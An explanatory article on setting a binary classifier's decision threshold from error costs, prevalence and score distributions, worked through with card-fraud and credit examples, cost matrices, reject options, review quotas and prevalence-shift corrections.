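# How costs, prevalence and score distributions set the decision threshold of a classifier

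## Scores, classes and errors: what the rest relies on

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative. In most classifiers, a model gives each case a numerical score, and a threshold turns the score into an action. Banks screen card payments and mail providers filter spam this way. The operator can move the threshold without changing the model. The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error, how common positives are, and how much the scores of the two classes overlap. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, use the same three factors to describe a person looking out of the window and deciding whether to cycle or drive to work.

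The theory is older than machine learning. Radar engineers had to tell the echo of an aircraft from random electrical noise, and *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* places that work between 1938 and 1945. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the mathematics of an ideal detector came mostly in the 1950s, when Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall developed it at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group and their colleague Spike Tanner applied it to human perception. The result was signal detection theory, which the psychologist John Swets later helped to bring into medical diagnosis. Doctors were by then working on the problem themselves. *Primer on certain elements of medical decision making* (McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein, 1975) discussed how to choose a cut-off on a continuous test according to health costs or financial costs. *The threshold approach to clinical decision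 making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived two threshold probabilities of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one and treat without further tests above the higher one, so the test is worth doing only in between. In machine learning the usual reference is a conference paper, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which started from a table of costs and derived both the threshold and a way to alter a training set to get the same effect.

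### From a payment to an action

When a customer pays by card, the bank has to approve or stop the payment using facts such as the amount, shop, country and hour, which are called features. A model combines the features into one score. The score only has to be higher when there is more evidence of fraud. It need not be a probability or lie between 0 and 1. Some methods produce a distance from a boundary, which can be any number, positive or negative.

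The bank then picks a cut-off, a value on the score scale, and flags every payment that scores above it. Flagging might mean refusing the payment, sending the customer a text message, or handing the case to a person. Fraud is the "positive" class here, as in a positive medical test, because it is what the bank is looking for.

The prevalence, or base rate, is the share of cases that are truly positive, written π. For card fraud it is tiny. About 0.01% of card payments in Cyprus in 2024 were fraudulent by number, or one in 10,000, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). By value the share was 0.015%. The two figures differ because frauds are not the same size as ordinary payments, and prevalence is the one that counts cases. (The EBA (2025), the European Union's banking regulator, put fraud at about 0.002% of the value of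 all payments in the European Economic Area, but that total includes bank transfers as well as cards.)

### The running example

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 payments, the scores of the legitimate ones follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of the fraudulent ones follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and mean 2. In signal detection theory, the gap between the means, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), so here d′ is 2. About 2.3% of legitimate payments score above 2, the mean for fraud, and about 2.3% of fraudulent payments score below 0, the mean for legitimate payments. Because the curves overlap, every cut-off produces errors of both kinds.

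A missed fraud costs 20, a false alarm costs 1 and a correct decision costs 0, in any unit. The cost ratio, which is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive, is therefore 20. Using the same costs for every transaction is a simplification. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, so each transaction has its own cost table.

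That leaves the prevalence, which is the number most likely to change from one place or month to another. For the definitions, suppose it is 1%: 100 frauds and 9,900 legitimate payments. This is a hundred times the Cypriot rate, so it fits a batch that an earlier filter has already narrowed down better than it fits raw card traffic. Suppose also that the bank sets its cut-off at 1, for no better reason than that 1 is halfway between the means. Four things can then happen to a payment:

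| | Truly fraudulent (100) | Truly legitimate (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** (score above 1) | 84 true positives, cost 0 | 1,571 false positives, cost 1 each |
| **Let through** (score of 1 or less) | 16 false negatives, cost 20 each | 8,329 true negatives, cost 0 |

The false-positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the bank flags, here 1,571 of the 9,900 legitimate payments, or about 16%. The false-negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses, here 16 of the 100 frauds, also 16%. The two rates match only because the cut-off is halfway between two curves of equal width. The true-positive rate is one minus the false-negative rate, here 84%. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and they use specificity for the share of negatives correctly let through.

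Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. The bank flags 1,655 payments and 84 of them are frauds, so precision is about 5%, and the other 95% of flagged payments are legitimate. The false-positive rate of 16% is the share of all legitimate payments that are flagged. Legitimate payments outnumber frauds so heavily that flagging even a modest share of them produces far more false alarms than detected frauds.

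The mistakes in the table cost 16 × 20 + 1,571 = 1,891. If the bank had flagged nothing, it would have lost 100 × 20 = 2,000. So a fairly capable model, with its cut-off at the value that seems natural, saves about 5% of the losses, and a different cut-off would save more.

### Ranking: the ROC curve and AUC

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At a cut-off of 0, the bank catches 98% of frauds and flags half of all legitimate payments. At a cut-off of 2, it catches half of the frauds and flags 2.3% of legitimate payments. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off. The curve does not show prevalence, because each rate is a share within a single class.

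The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 means the scores rank no better than chance and 1 means they rank perfectly. In the running example, the score of a random fraud minus the score of a random legitimate payment is normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is 0.92.

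*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports a respectable AUC of 0.91 for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on data from 894 women. The paper also uses ADNEX to show that AUC does not measure whether the probabilities are the right size. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. But doctors often use ADNEX with a threshold of 10%, and after the division no patient could score above 1%, so nobody would get the more extensive operation, however obvious the cancer.

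Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim, made by some researchers, that AUC is misleading when positives are rare. They argue that AUC measures how well scores separate the classes at any prevalence, but that no AUC value makes a model "useful" because AUC doesn't include costs. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that AUC describes an ideally corrected version of the model, and so often overstates how far one can rely on the scores the model actually produces. This disagreement matters little for choosing a threshold, because on either view one can't choose it from the AUC alone.

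### From scores to probabilities

When a payment has a score of 2, the bank wants to know how likely it is to be fraud. This is the posterior probability, the probability that a case is positive given its score (or its features). The two bell curves give the probability of a score given the class, which Landy notes in *Signal Detection Theory* is backwards for someone who has the score and wants the class. The curves therefore do not supply the posterior probability directly.

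Bayes' rule turns it round. The rule is simplest in odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds, π/(1 − π), are the odds of fraud before anyone has seen the score. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the score is among fraudulent payments than among legitimate ones, or the height of the fraud curve at that score divided by the height of the legitimate curve. The posterior probability of fraud is π times the height of the fraud curve, divided by the overall density of that score. The posterior probability of a legitimate payment is (1 − π) times the height of the legitimate curve, divided by the same density. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the density and leaves the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

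For the running example the likelihood ratio at score s works out as

exp(−(s − 2)²/2) / exp(−s²/2) = exp(2s − 2).

The likelihood ratio equals 1 at a score of 1, so that score favors neither class. Each further point multiplies the ratio by about 7.4, to 7.4 at a score of 2 and 55 at a score of 3.

With a prevalence of 1%, the prior odds of fraud are 1 to 99. A payment that scores 2, the average for fraud, has posterior odds of 7.4 to 99, or about a 7% probability of fraud. At a score of 3 the probability is 36%, so the payment is still probably legitimate. It may nevertheless be right to stop it. Elkan points out that refusing a large card transaction can be rational even when it is most likely legitimate.

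If the prevalence rises to 10% and nothing else changes, the prior odds become 1 to 9. The same model still gives the payment a score of 2, but the payment's chance of being a fraud rises from 7% to 45%.

It is therefore useful to distinguish a cut-off, which is a score, from a probability threshold, written p*, which is the probability of being positive above which flagging has the lower expected cost. Costs alone determine p* (when correct decisions cost nothing, it is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two error costs). The cut-off is the score at which the posterior probability reaches p*, so it also depends on the prevalence and the score distributions of the two classes. Many writers use "threshold" for both, which is most confusing when a model's scores run from 0 to 1 and look like probabilities but are not.

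Scores are calibrated if they can be read as probabilities. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, define this to mean that among cases with score s, the share of positives is s, for every value of s. So 30% of all payments scored 0.3 should turn out to be frauds. Checking this takes many cases, because no single case can confirm or refute it. The survey reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Forecasters gave a chance of between 40 and 49% on 15 occasions, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little too low.

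With calibrated scores the two scales coincide, and the bank can use p* as its cut-off. The scores in the running example are nowhere near calibrated (plenty of them are negative), but a formula converts them. At a prevalence of 1%,

probability of fraud = 1 / (1 + 99 × exp(2 − 2s)).

This is a logistic curve, and Silva Filho and colleagues note that the logistic shape follows from assuming normal scores with equal variance in each class. The 99 in the formula is the odds against fraud at a prevalence of 1%. At a prevalence of 10%, the odds would be 9. If a bank kept using 99, its probabilities would be miscalibrated, even though the model would still rank payments equally well.

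A calibrated classifier is not necessarily useful. A system that gave each of the 10,000 payments a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the bank choose which ones to flag. Flores and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who announces the long-run average every day. They also point out that a single decision needs less than full calibration. If the threshold is 0.1, the model can assign 0.6 to cases whose true probability is 0.8 without harm, since the bank flags them either way. The model only has to put cases on the correct side of 0.1. But a bank that expects its costs or prevalence to change needs probabilities it can trust over the whole range in which the threshold might fall.

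## From a cost matrix to a probability threshold

A bank that trusts its probabilities still has to decide how likely fraud must be before it acts. The answer depends on four costs, because the bank has two actions and a payment has two possible true classes. Elkan sets the costs out in a matrix, where C(i, j) is the cost of predicting class i when the true class is j. With 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the first index is the bank's action and the second is the truth:

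| | Truly legitimate (0) | Truly fraudulent (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Let through** (0) | c00 | c01 (false negative) |
| **Flag** (1) | c10 (false positive) | c11 |

In the running example, c01 is 20, c10 is 1 and the other two costs are zero. But correct decisions can also have nonzero costs. Someone has to phone the customer even when the fraud is real, and a legitimate payment earns the bank a fee, which is a negative cost.

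The bank doesn't know which column it is in, so it weights the columns by their probabilities. For a payment with features x, it chooses the action i that minimizes

Σj P(j|x) C(i, j).

The usual argument for minimizing an average comes from decision theory. According to *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023), basic requirements of rational choice imply that an agent has a set of utilities and maximizes their expected value.

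Write p for P(1|x), the probability that the payment is fraudulent. Flagging it costs (1 − p)c10 + p·c11 on average, and letting it through costs (1 − p)c00 + p·c01. Flagging is at least as cheap when

(1 − p)(c10 − c00) ≤ p(c01 − c11).

The threshold is the value of p that makes the two sides equal:

p* = (c10 − c00) / (c10 − c00 + c01 − c11).

With the running example's costs, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. At a prevalence of 1%, the earlier payment with a score of 2 had a 7% chance of being fraud. Letting it through costs 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 on average and flagging it costs 0.93 × 1 = 0.93, so the bank should flag it, even though 93% of such payments are legitimate.

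When correct decisions cost nothing and r is the cost ratio, the formula shortens to p* = 1/(1 + r):

| Cost ratio | p* | A payment with a 7% chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Let through |
| 5 | 16.7% | Let through |
| 20 | 4.8% | Flag |
| 99 | 1% | Flag |

The first row, where all errors cost the same, is the default in most classification software. Reweighting the training examples is an alternative to changing the threshold when costs are unequal. In the last row p* equals the prevalence, so a bank without a model would lose the same amount by flagging every payment as by flagging none.

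### Which matrices make sense

Elkan's "reasonableness" conditions require that a mistake cost more than the correct decision for the same true class (c10 > c00 and c01 > c11). If only the first fails, flagging a legitimate payment costs no more than approving it, so the bank should flag everything. If only the second fails, it should flag nothing. The second condition can easily fail for small payments. If handling a flagged payment costs €10, the bank loses more by flagging a €5 fraud than by approving it.

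Elkan leaves it to the reader to analyze the case where both conditions fail. Both differences are then negative, so the inequality reverses and the bank should flag payments whose probability is *below* p*. A matrix like that usually means somebody has swapped the labels.

With more than two classes, the same check compares rows. In Elkan's usage, one row dominates another if it costs at least as much in every column, so the optimal policy never needs the dominating row. Game theorists normally use the word the other way round, calling the inferior option dominated. In a two-class matrix that meets the reasonableness conditions, neither row dominates the other.

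The formula for p* contains four costs, but the decisions depend on only one number. Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding a constant to a column doesn't change the decisions. If every fraud costs the bank an extra 3 whether or not anyone catches it, the bank has no reason to act differently. We can therefore subtract c00 from the first column and c11 from the second, which sets the costs of correct decisions to zero and the costs of errors to c10 − c00 and c01 − c11. Multiplying the whole matrix by a positive constant only changes the units, so the decisions depend only on the ratio of these two differences, which is the general form of the cost ratio.

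### A matrix with wrong totals and the right threshold

Elkan's best example is the German credit dataset, a set of loan applications that its publishers supplied with a cost matrix. The positive class here is default, and flagging means denying the loan:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | 0 | 5 |
| **Deny** | 1 | 0 |

The costs in this matrix are inconsistent, though the reasoning behind them sounds plausible. Correct decisions cost nothing, a bad loan loses the principal of 5, and turning away a good customer loses a profit of 1. But a bank that denies a loan has the same cash afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries in the "deny" row should be equal. They differ because the matrix measures the lost profit relative to making the loan, but the lost principal relative to denying it.

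Elkan tests the matrix by comparing two groups of customers. The first has one customer of each of the four types, and the bank's assets change by 0 + 0 − 5 + 1 = −4. The second has four customers who all borrow and repay, for a change of +4. Any sound accounting should show a difference of 8 between the groups, but the published matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

A coherent version measures everything from the bank's position before the decision:

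| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | −1 | 5 |
| **Deny** | 0 | 0 |

The totals are now 4 and −4, which differ by 8, as they should. The threshold is 1/(1 + 5) with the published matrix and (0 + 1)/(0 + 1 + 5 − 0) with the coherent one, so in both cases the bank should deny the loan when the probability of default exceeds 1/6. The coherent matrix is the published one with 1 subtracted from the "would repay" column. Subtracting a constant from a column can't change a decision, but it lowers each total by 1 for every customer who would repay. The first group has two such customers and the second has four, which accounts for the missing 2.

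A bank could therefore use the published matrix to decide on loans, but not to compare two branches whose customers differ or to forecast its profit. Mixing baselines *within* a column is worse because it can change the decisions. Suppose the bank records the profit on a good loan as −1 and also charges itself 1 for turning a good customer away. This counts the same profit twice and raises the threshold from 1/6 to 2/7, so the bank approves loans that lose money on average. Elkan recommends accounting in benefits instead of costs, because the state before the decision is then a natural baseline for every cell.

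### When the cost depends on the case

A stolen card used for $10,000 does more damage than one used for $10. In Elkan's benefit matrix for a card payment of x dollars, refusing a fraud is worth $20, since it may prevent further fraud and help to catch a criminal. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20, because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraud loses x, and approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of x. Putting these into the formula gives

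p* = (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

Each payment now has its own threshold. A payment with a 7% chance of fraud should go through only if it is for less than about $340.

Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, use a simpler matrix. Handling a flagged payment costs a fixed sum whether or not it is fraud, a missed fraud costs the amount, and an approved legitimate payment costs nothing. The threshold is then the handling cost divided by the amount. With a handling cost of €10, a €1,000 payment with a 10% chance of fraud has an expected loss of €100 if the bank lets it through and €10 if it steps in. The two matrices give these thresholds:

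| Amount (dollars or euros) | Elkan's matrix | Höppner and colleagues, handling cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 100% (never flag) |
| 100 | 15% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 20 on the largest payment, mostly because the banks respond differently to a flag. Elkan's bank refuses the payment and loses its 2%, so the cost of a false alarm grows with the amount and the threshold levels off near 2%. The other bank makes a phone call, which costs the same for any amount.

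Thresholds this low require very accurate probabilities. Höppner and colleagues assume true calibrated probabilities, and at a threshold of 0.1% an error of a few tenths of a percentage point can reverse the decision. They also found that error counts are a poor guide to how much money a classifier saves. On 31,763 transactions from a large bank, 506 of them fraudulent, a logistic regression trained on these costs had the highest savings but the worst F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with the true-positive rate and weights every fraud equally.

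The bank knows the amount when it decides, but a lender doesn't know how much it will recover from a borrower who defaults, so it has to estimate the cost as well as the probability of default. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, warn that cost and probability are not independent in general. If the borrowers most likely to default also leave the least to recover, the average loss over all defaulters will underestimate the loss from the riskiest applicants.

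### Costs that nobody knows, and costs that spill over

Often the bank doesn't know its cost matrix. A popular substitute is to take the cost ratio from the class sizes. If legitimate payments outnumber frauds by 99 to 1, a missed fraud is assigned 99 times the cost of a false alarm. SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Cost-Sensitive Learning* list this as a common heuristic, and the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning* calls it "usually a good heuristic".

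This heuristic is hard to justify for choosing a threshold, because the class sizes contain no information about what an error costs. It always sets p* equal to the prevalence, so the bank flags every payment that is more suspicious than average. In the running example, that puts the cut-off at a score of 1, the halfway cut-off that saved only 5% of the losses. A bank that can estimate a range for its costs would do better to look for a cut-off that performs acceptably across that range.

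The rule also takes each payment separately and assumes that the costs add up, which isn't true of fraud on a stolen card. The Handbook notes that a missed fraud costs the bank the amount, plus any further fraudulent use of the card and some damage to its reputation. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns that if the bank looks only at the transaction's value, the early frauds on a stolen card may escape notice. This could matter a lot, because about a third of the frauds in the public card dataset that Höppner and colleagues used were for roughly €1.10 or less. With a handling cost of €10 and a loss equal to the amount, the rule would have the bank ignore all of them.

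The remedy is to enter the whole expected consequence of a missed fraud in its cell of the matrix. If missing a €1 fraud leads on average to another €300 of fraud on the same card, the threshold is 10/301, or 3.3%, and small payments are again worth checking. Elkan's $20 for refusing a fraud is a crude allowance for such consequences. Estimating them properly is harder, because they depend on what the bank will do about the later payments.

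### When there are too few people to check

The costs in the matrix also have to stay the same however many payments the bank flags. In the running example, 414 of the 10,000 payments have a fraud probability above 4.8%, and 58 of those are frauds. If the fraud team can handle only 100 payments, the bank can't follow the rule. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) observes that a cost-sensitive classifier can flag more cases than the budget allows, in which case someone has to reduce the number flagged.

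If the team picked 100 of the 414 payments at random, it would catch 14 frauds and the batch would cost about 1,810. If the bank ranked the payments by fraud probability and sent the top 100, the team would catch 32 and the batch would cost about 1,430. The quota of 100 then replaces p* with a threshold of 15.9%, the fraud probability of the hundredth-ranked payment in this batch.

Economists would describe the change with a shadow price, the value of one more unit of a scarce resource. Letting the hundredth payment through would cost 0.159 × 20 = 3.18 on average, and flagging it costs 0.84, so one more place in the queue would save about 2.34. If the bank adds 2.34 to the cost of every flag, right or wrong, the ordinary formula gives the same 15.9% threshold (3.34/21). *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) derives the same structure for two agents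 that share a workload. One agent takes the cases where its advantage is largest, up to its capacity, and the threshold is the difference between the two agents' shadow prices.

Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, prove that when the aim is to catch as many positives as possible within a quota, the best classifier flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios until the quota is full. They also show that this classifier matches an ordinary error-minimizing classifier for a population with a different prevalence. For the quota of 100, that prevalence is about 5% instead of 1%. Their objective doesn't include the cost of false alarms, so it suits a team that clearly can't review every case worth flagging. A team with room for 1,000 payments should still stop at 414, because the rest cost more to flag than to let through.

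If costs vary from case to case, the ranking should use the expected saving instead of the probability. A €5,000 payment with a 2% chance of fraud has an expected loss of €100, and a €200 payment with a 30% chance has an expected loss of €60, so the team should check the €5,000 payment first if both take equally long. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, prove that this greedy order is optimal even when the bank doesn't know how many staff will turn up. Cases earlier in the queue are more likely to be checked, so putting a less valuable case ahead of a more valuable one can only lower the expected total saving.

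Both groups also argue that the model itself should be trained to account for capacity. Vanderschueren and colleagues object that ordinary training gives equal weight to cases that nobody will reach. They report higher expected profit and precision from a model trained to rank, and Fraiman and Fraiman report a similar gain for a capacity-aware method over moving the threshold. These gains are consistent with the ranking rule. With the true probabilities, ranking by expected saving would already be optimal and training could add nothing. The gains arise because the models are imperfect and can perform better at the top of the list by performing worse at the bottom.

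### Risk aversion

Minimizing the average loss treats a certain loss of 1 as equal to a 5% chance of losing 20, which many people wouldn't do. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) proves that a risk-averse person accepts a gamble only if the chance of winning exceeds loss/(loss + gain), the chance at which a risk-neutral person is indifferent. A loan in the German example gains 1 or loses 5, so a risk-neutral bank lends when the chance of repayment is above 5/6. A risk-averse bank requires a higher chance, so it starts denying loans at a default probability below 1/6.

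How far the threshold falls below the risk-neutral 16.7% depends on the bank's capital. Suppose the bank values money by its logarithm, a standard way to model risk aversion. With capital of 10, it should deny loans with a default probability above 12%. With capital of 1,000, its threshold is 16.6%, almost the risk-neutral value. Elkan's rule still works in both cases if the matrix contains utilities instead of sums of money.

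In medicine, the stakes are large for the patient. Felder and Mayrhofer (2014) find in *Risk Preferences* that risk aversion lowers the thresholds for testing and treating, because effective treatment protects the patient against the worst outcome, which is being ill and untreated.

Greater caution can raise the threshold as well as lower it. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) considers a decision-maker who gives extra weight to the worst total losses. As a hospital becomes more risk-averse in this sense, its threshold might first rise, to save resources, and then fall sharply once the worst scenarios are all epidemics. The costs of individual decisions are then no longer separate, because an epidemic makes many decisions go wrong together.

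Another cautious approach ignores the average loss. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), the decision-maker picks the action that guarantees the best outcome with a chosen high probability, say 95%. A bank using this rule would let a card payment through if the chance of fraud is at most 5% and flag it otherwise. Unless fraud is almost certain, the best guarantee from flagging is a loss no worse than 1. The threshold is 5% whether a missed fraud costs 20 or 2,000, which is strange if the size of the loss should matter, and is a reason to prefer utilities where they are available.

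### A third action

Many systems can also pass a doubtful case to a person. C. K. Chow worked out the best way to do this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Researchers call it the reject option, where "reject" means declining to decide, not declining the payment. If either error costs 1 and a referral costs c, the system should refer a case whenever the better of the two ordinary actions has an expected cost of at least c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes this rule as two probability thresholds: the system flags a case above 1 − c, clears it below c, and refers it in between.

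With unequal costs, the two thresholds are no longer symmetrical. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the general formulas. Suppose the bank in the running example can block a payment automatically, and a referral costs 0.4 and always ends in the right decision. Letting a payment through is cheaper than referring it if 20p < 0.4, so the lower threshold is 2%. Blocking it is cheaper than referring it if 1 − p < 0.4, so the upper threshold is 60%. At a prevalence of 1%, the bank would block 9 of the 10,000 payments and refer about 940.

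Referral is worth having only if it costs less than 20/21, or about 0.95. That is the expected cost of both blocking and letting through at p*, and at any other probability one of the two has a lower expected cost.

Hu also shows that a cost matrix with a reject option has six costs but at most two independent parameters, because the costs affect decisions only by setting two thresholds. Quite different matrices can therefore produce the same classifier, so one can't recover the costs from its behavior.

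If the bank has too few reviewers for 940 referrals, a shadow price again raises the cost of each referral, and the two thresholds move toward p*. Reviewers should then see the payments with a fraud probability around 4.8%, where their judgment saves the most, while the system blocks the most suspicious payments without review.

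## How prevalence and score distributions place the cut-off

Since p* depends only on costs, the bank in the running example should flag a payment once its probability of fraud reaches 4.8%, whether fraud makes up a tenth of the batch or a thousandth. But the same score corresponds to a higher probability of fraud when fraud is more common, so a bank that sets its cut-off on the score has to change that cut-off when the prevalence changes.

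Write c_FP for the extra cost of a false positive over a true negative, and c_FN for the extra cost of a false negative over a true positive (1 and 20 here). A probability of p* corresponds to odds of c_FP to c_FN, or 1 to 20. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the bank should flag a payment when

likelihood ratio > (1 − π)c_FP / (π c_FN).

At a prevalence of 10%, the right-hand side is 0.45, so the bank should flag even some payments whose scores are more typical of legitimate customers. The right-hand side rises to 4.95 at a prevalence of 1% and to about 50 at 0.1%.

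The same rule follows from the total cost of a cut-off, which Lynn and colleagues write as a sum over the four possible outcomes. If the bank raises its cut-off slightly, it misses a few more frauds, at a cost proportional to π c_FN times the height of the fraud curve at that score. It also avoids some false alarms, which saves an amount proportional to (1 − π)c_FP times the height of the legitimate curve. At the best cut-off, the added cost equals the saving. On a graph, this is the score where the two curves cross after each is multiplied by its class's frequency and error cost.

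*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (De la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues, 2025) used such scaled curves to design a task for rats. A rat heard a sound and poked its nose into one of two ports to classify the sound as low or high. In one condition, an ambiguous sound played on a quarter of trials and every correct answer earned a reward. In another, the same sound played on half of the trials, but a correct answer to it earned a reward only a quarter of the time. The researchers adjusted the other sounds so that frequency times reward was halved for every sound. This made the scaled curves half as high, but they crossed in the same place, so the best cut-off was the same. The rats, and pigeons in a similar visual task, settled on cut-offs that maximized their total reward in every condition.

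### Updating an old probability

Many models produce a probability instead of a raw score. Suppose the bank's model was well calibrated when 10% of payments were fraudulent, and the prevalence has since dropped to 1%. Its probabilities are now too high. Elkan's Theorem 2 gives the correction. If p is a payment's correct probability of fraud at an old prevalence b, its correct probability at a new prevalence b′ is

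p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′).

The theorem assumes that the distribution of features within each class has not changed. The proof uses Bayes' rule twice. Let e be the number of times likelier the payment's features are among legitimate payments than among frauds (the likelihood ratio upside down). Bayes' rule for the old population gives

p = b / (b + (1 − b)e).

Since neither class has changed internally, the new population has the same e:

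p′ = b′ / (b′ + (1 − b′)e).

Solving the first equation gives e = b(1 − p) / (p(1 − b)). Putting this into the second equation and multiplying top and bottom by p(1 − b) gives

p′ = b′p(1 − b) / (b′p(1 − b) + (1 − b′)b(1 − p)),

and multiplying out the brackets gives the theorem. Elkan notes that p and b do not contain enough information to work out how common the features are in each class. The proof works because it needs only the ratio.

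The formula is much easier to remember in odds:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

When the prevalence drops from 10% to 1%, the prior odds drop from 1/9 to 1/99, so the bank should divide every payment's odds by 11. A payment with an old probability of 0.30 has odds of 3/7. Dividing by 11 gives 3/77, which is a probability of 0.0375. The old probability was far above p* and the new one is below it, so the bank should now let the payment through.

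| Probability at 10% prevalence | Probability at 1% prevalence | Action at 10% | Action at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | Flag | Let through |
| 10% | 1% | Flag | Let through |
| 30% | 3.75% | Flag | Let through |
| 50% | 8.3% | Flag | Flag |
| 90% | 45% | Flag | Flag |

A payment of average suspicion (10% before, 1% after) stays average, and the payments stay in the same order.

The bank could instead leave the old probabilities alone and move the threshold on them. The odds at p* are 1/20, and multiplying by 11 gives 11/20, or a probability of 0.355. On the old scale, then, the threshold has moved from 0.048 to 0.355. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, gives a general formula for this threshold, which in the present notation is

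c_FP(1 − b′)/(1 − b) ÷ [c_FP(1 − b′)/(1 − b) + c_FN b′/b].

With the bank's numbers this is 1.1/(1.1 + 2), again 0.355. (The two costs have changed places in Tasche's printed version, which makes no difference when they are equal.)

*Posterior Adaptation With New Priors* (Davis, 2020) uses simulated data to compare updating a classifier's probabilities with moving its cut-off. Davis drew 10,000 values from two normal distributions whose means were 2 standard deviations apart. With equally common classes and equal error costs, the best cut-off was 0, halfway between the means. He then drew another 10,000 values with the classes in a ratio of 80 to 20. The error rate on these was 15.9% with the old probabilities and 11.2% with the updated ones. Moving the cut-off to 0.69 gave exactly the same results as updating the probabilities. Errors in the larger class fell from 1,269 to 362, while errors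 in the smaller class rose from 319 to 756. This change lowers the total cost if all errors cost the same, but raises it if the smaller class is fraud and missing a case costs 20 times as much as a false alarm.

Davis recovers the likelihoods by finding an eigenvector of a matrix, but it is simpler to divide each class's posterior probability by its old prior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, so this division gives the likelihoods up to a common factor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) uses this for any number of classes. It multiplies each class's old probability by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

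A scenario from Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, shows why this matters with several classes. A bank uses a model to sort customers' messages and sends a message to a person whenever the model is less than 90% confident. One message in ten was a complaint when the bank chose that threshold, but after an outage four in ten are. Suppose the rest were card questions (30%) and everything else (60%), and that these have shrunk to 20% and 40%. The bank should multiply the probability of a complaint by 4 and the other two by 2/3, then rescale:

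| Old probabilities (complaint, card question, other) | Updated probabilities |
|---|---|
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 72%, 20%, 8% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 90%, 7.5%, 2.5% |
| 10%, 90%, 0% | 40%, 60%, 0% |

The most likely class for the first message has changed. The second message now reaches the 90% threshold, so the model can handle it alone. The third used to reach the threshold as a card question but no longer does, so a person should read it.

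### The probabilities that go into the formula

Elkan stresses that Theorem 2 applies to true probabilities, but a model supplies only estimates. The correction multiplies the odds, so it preserves any error in them. Suppose the model gave the payment with a true probability of 0.30 an estimate of 0.46, which doubles its odds. After the drop in prevalence, the corrected estimate is 7.2% instead of 3.75%, and the bank flags a payment that it should let through. The same error did no harm at the old prevalence because 0.30 and 0.46 were both well above the threshold.

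Iqbal and his co-authors found that a model's existing calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and how often it is right) can matter more than a shift in prevalence. They tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns probabilities for whatever options the user supplies. Before any shift, its calibration error was already 9.5 percentage points on financial sentiment and 27.9 on hate speech. The researchers then resampled the test data to change the class frequencies. Under moderate shifts, Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than that of a conventional fine-tuned classifier on only one of five datasets, where the difference was 1.7 points. For a model like this, fixing the calibration should come before adjusting for prevalence.

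No change in prevalence can move a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In the last row of the message table, "other" stays at 0% however prevalence changes. Iqbal and colleagues point out that Jev sometimes gives the correct answer a probability of zero, and no prevalence correction can fix that.

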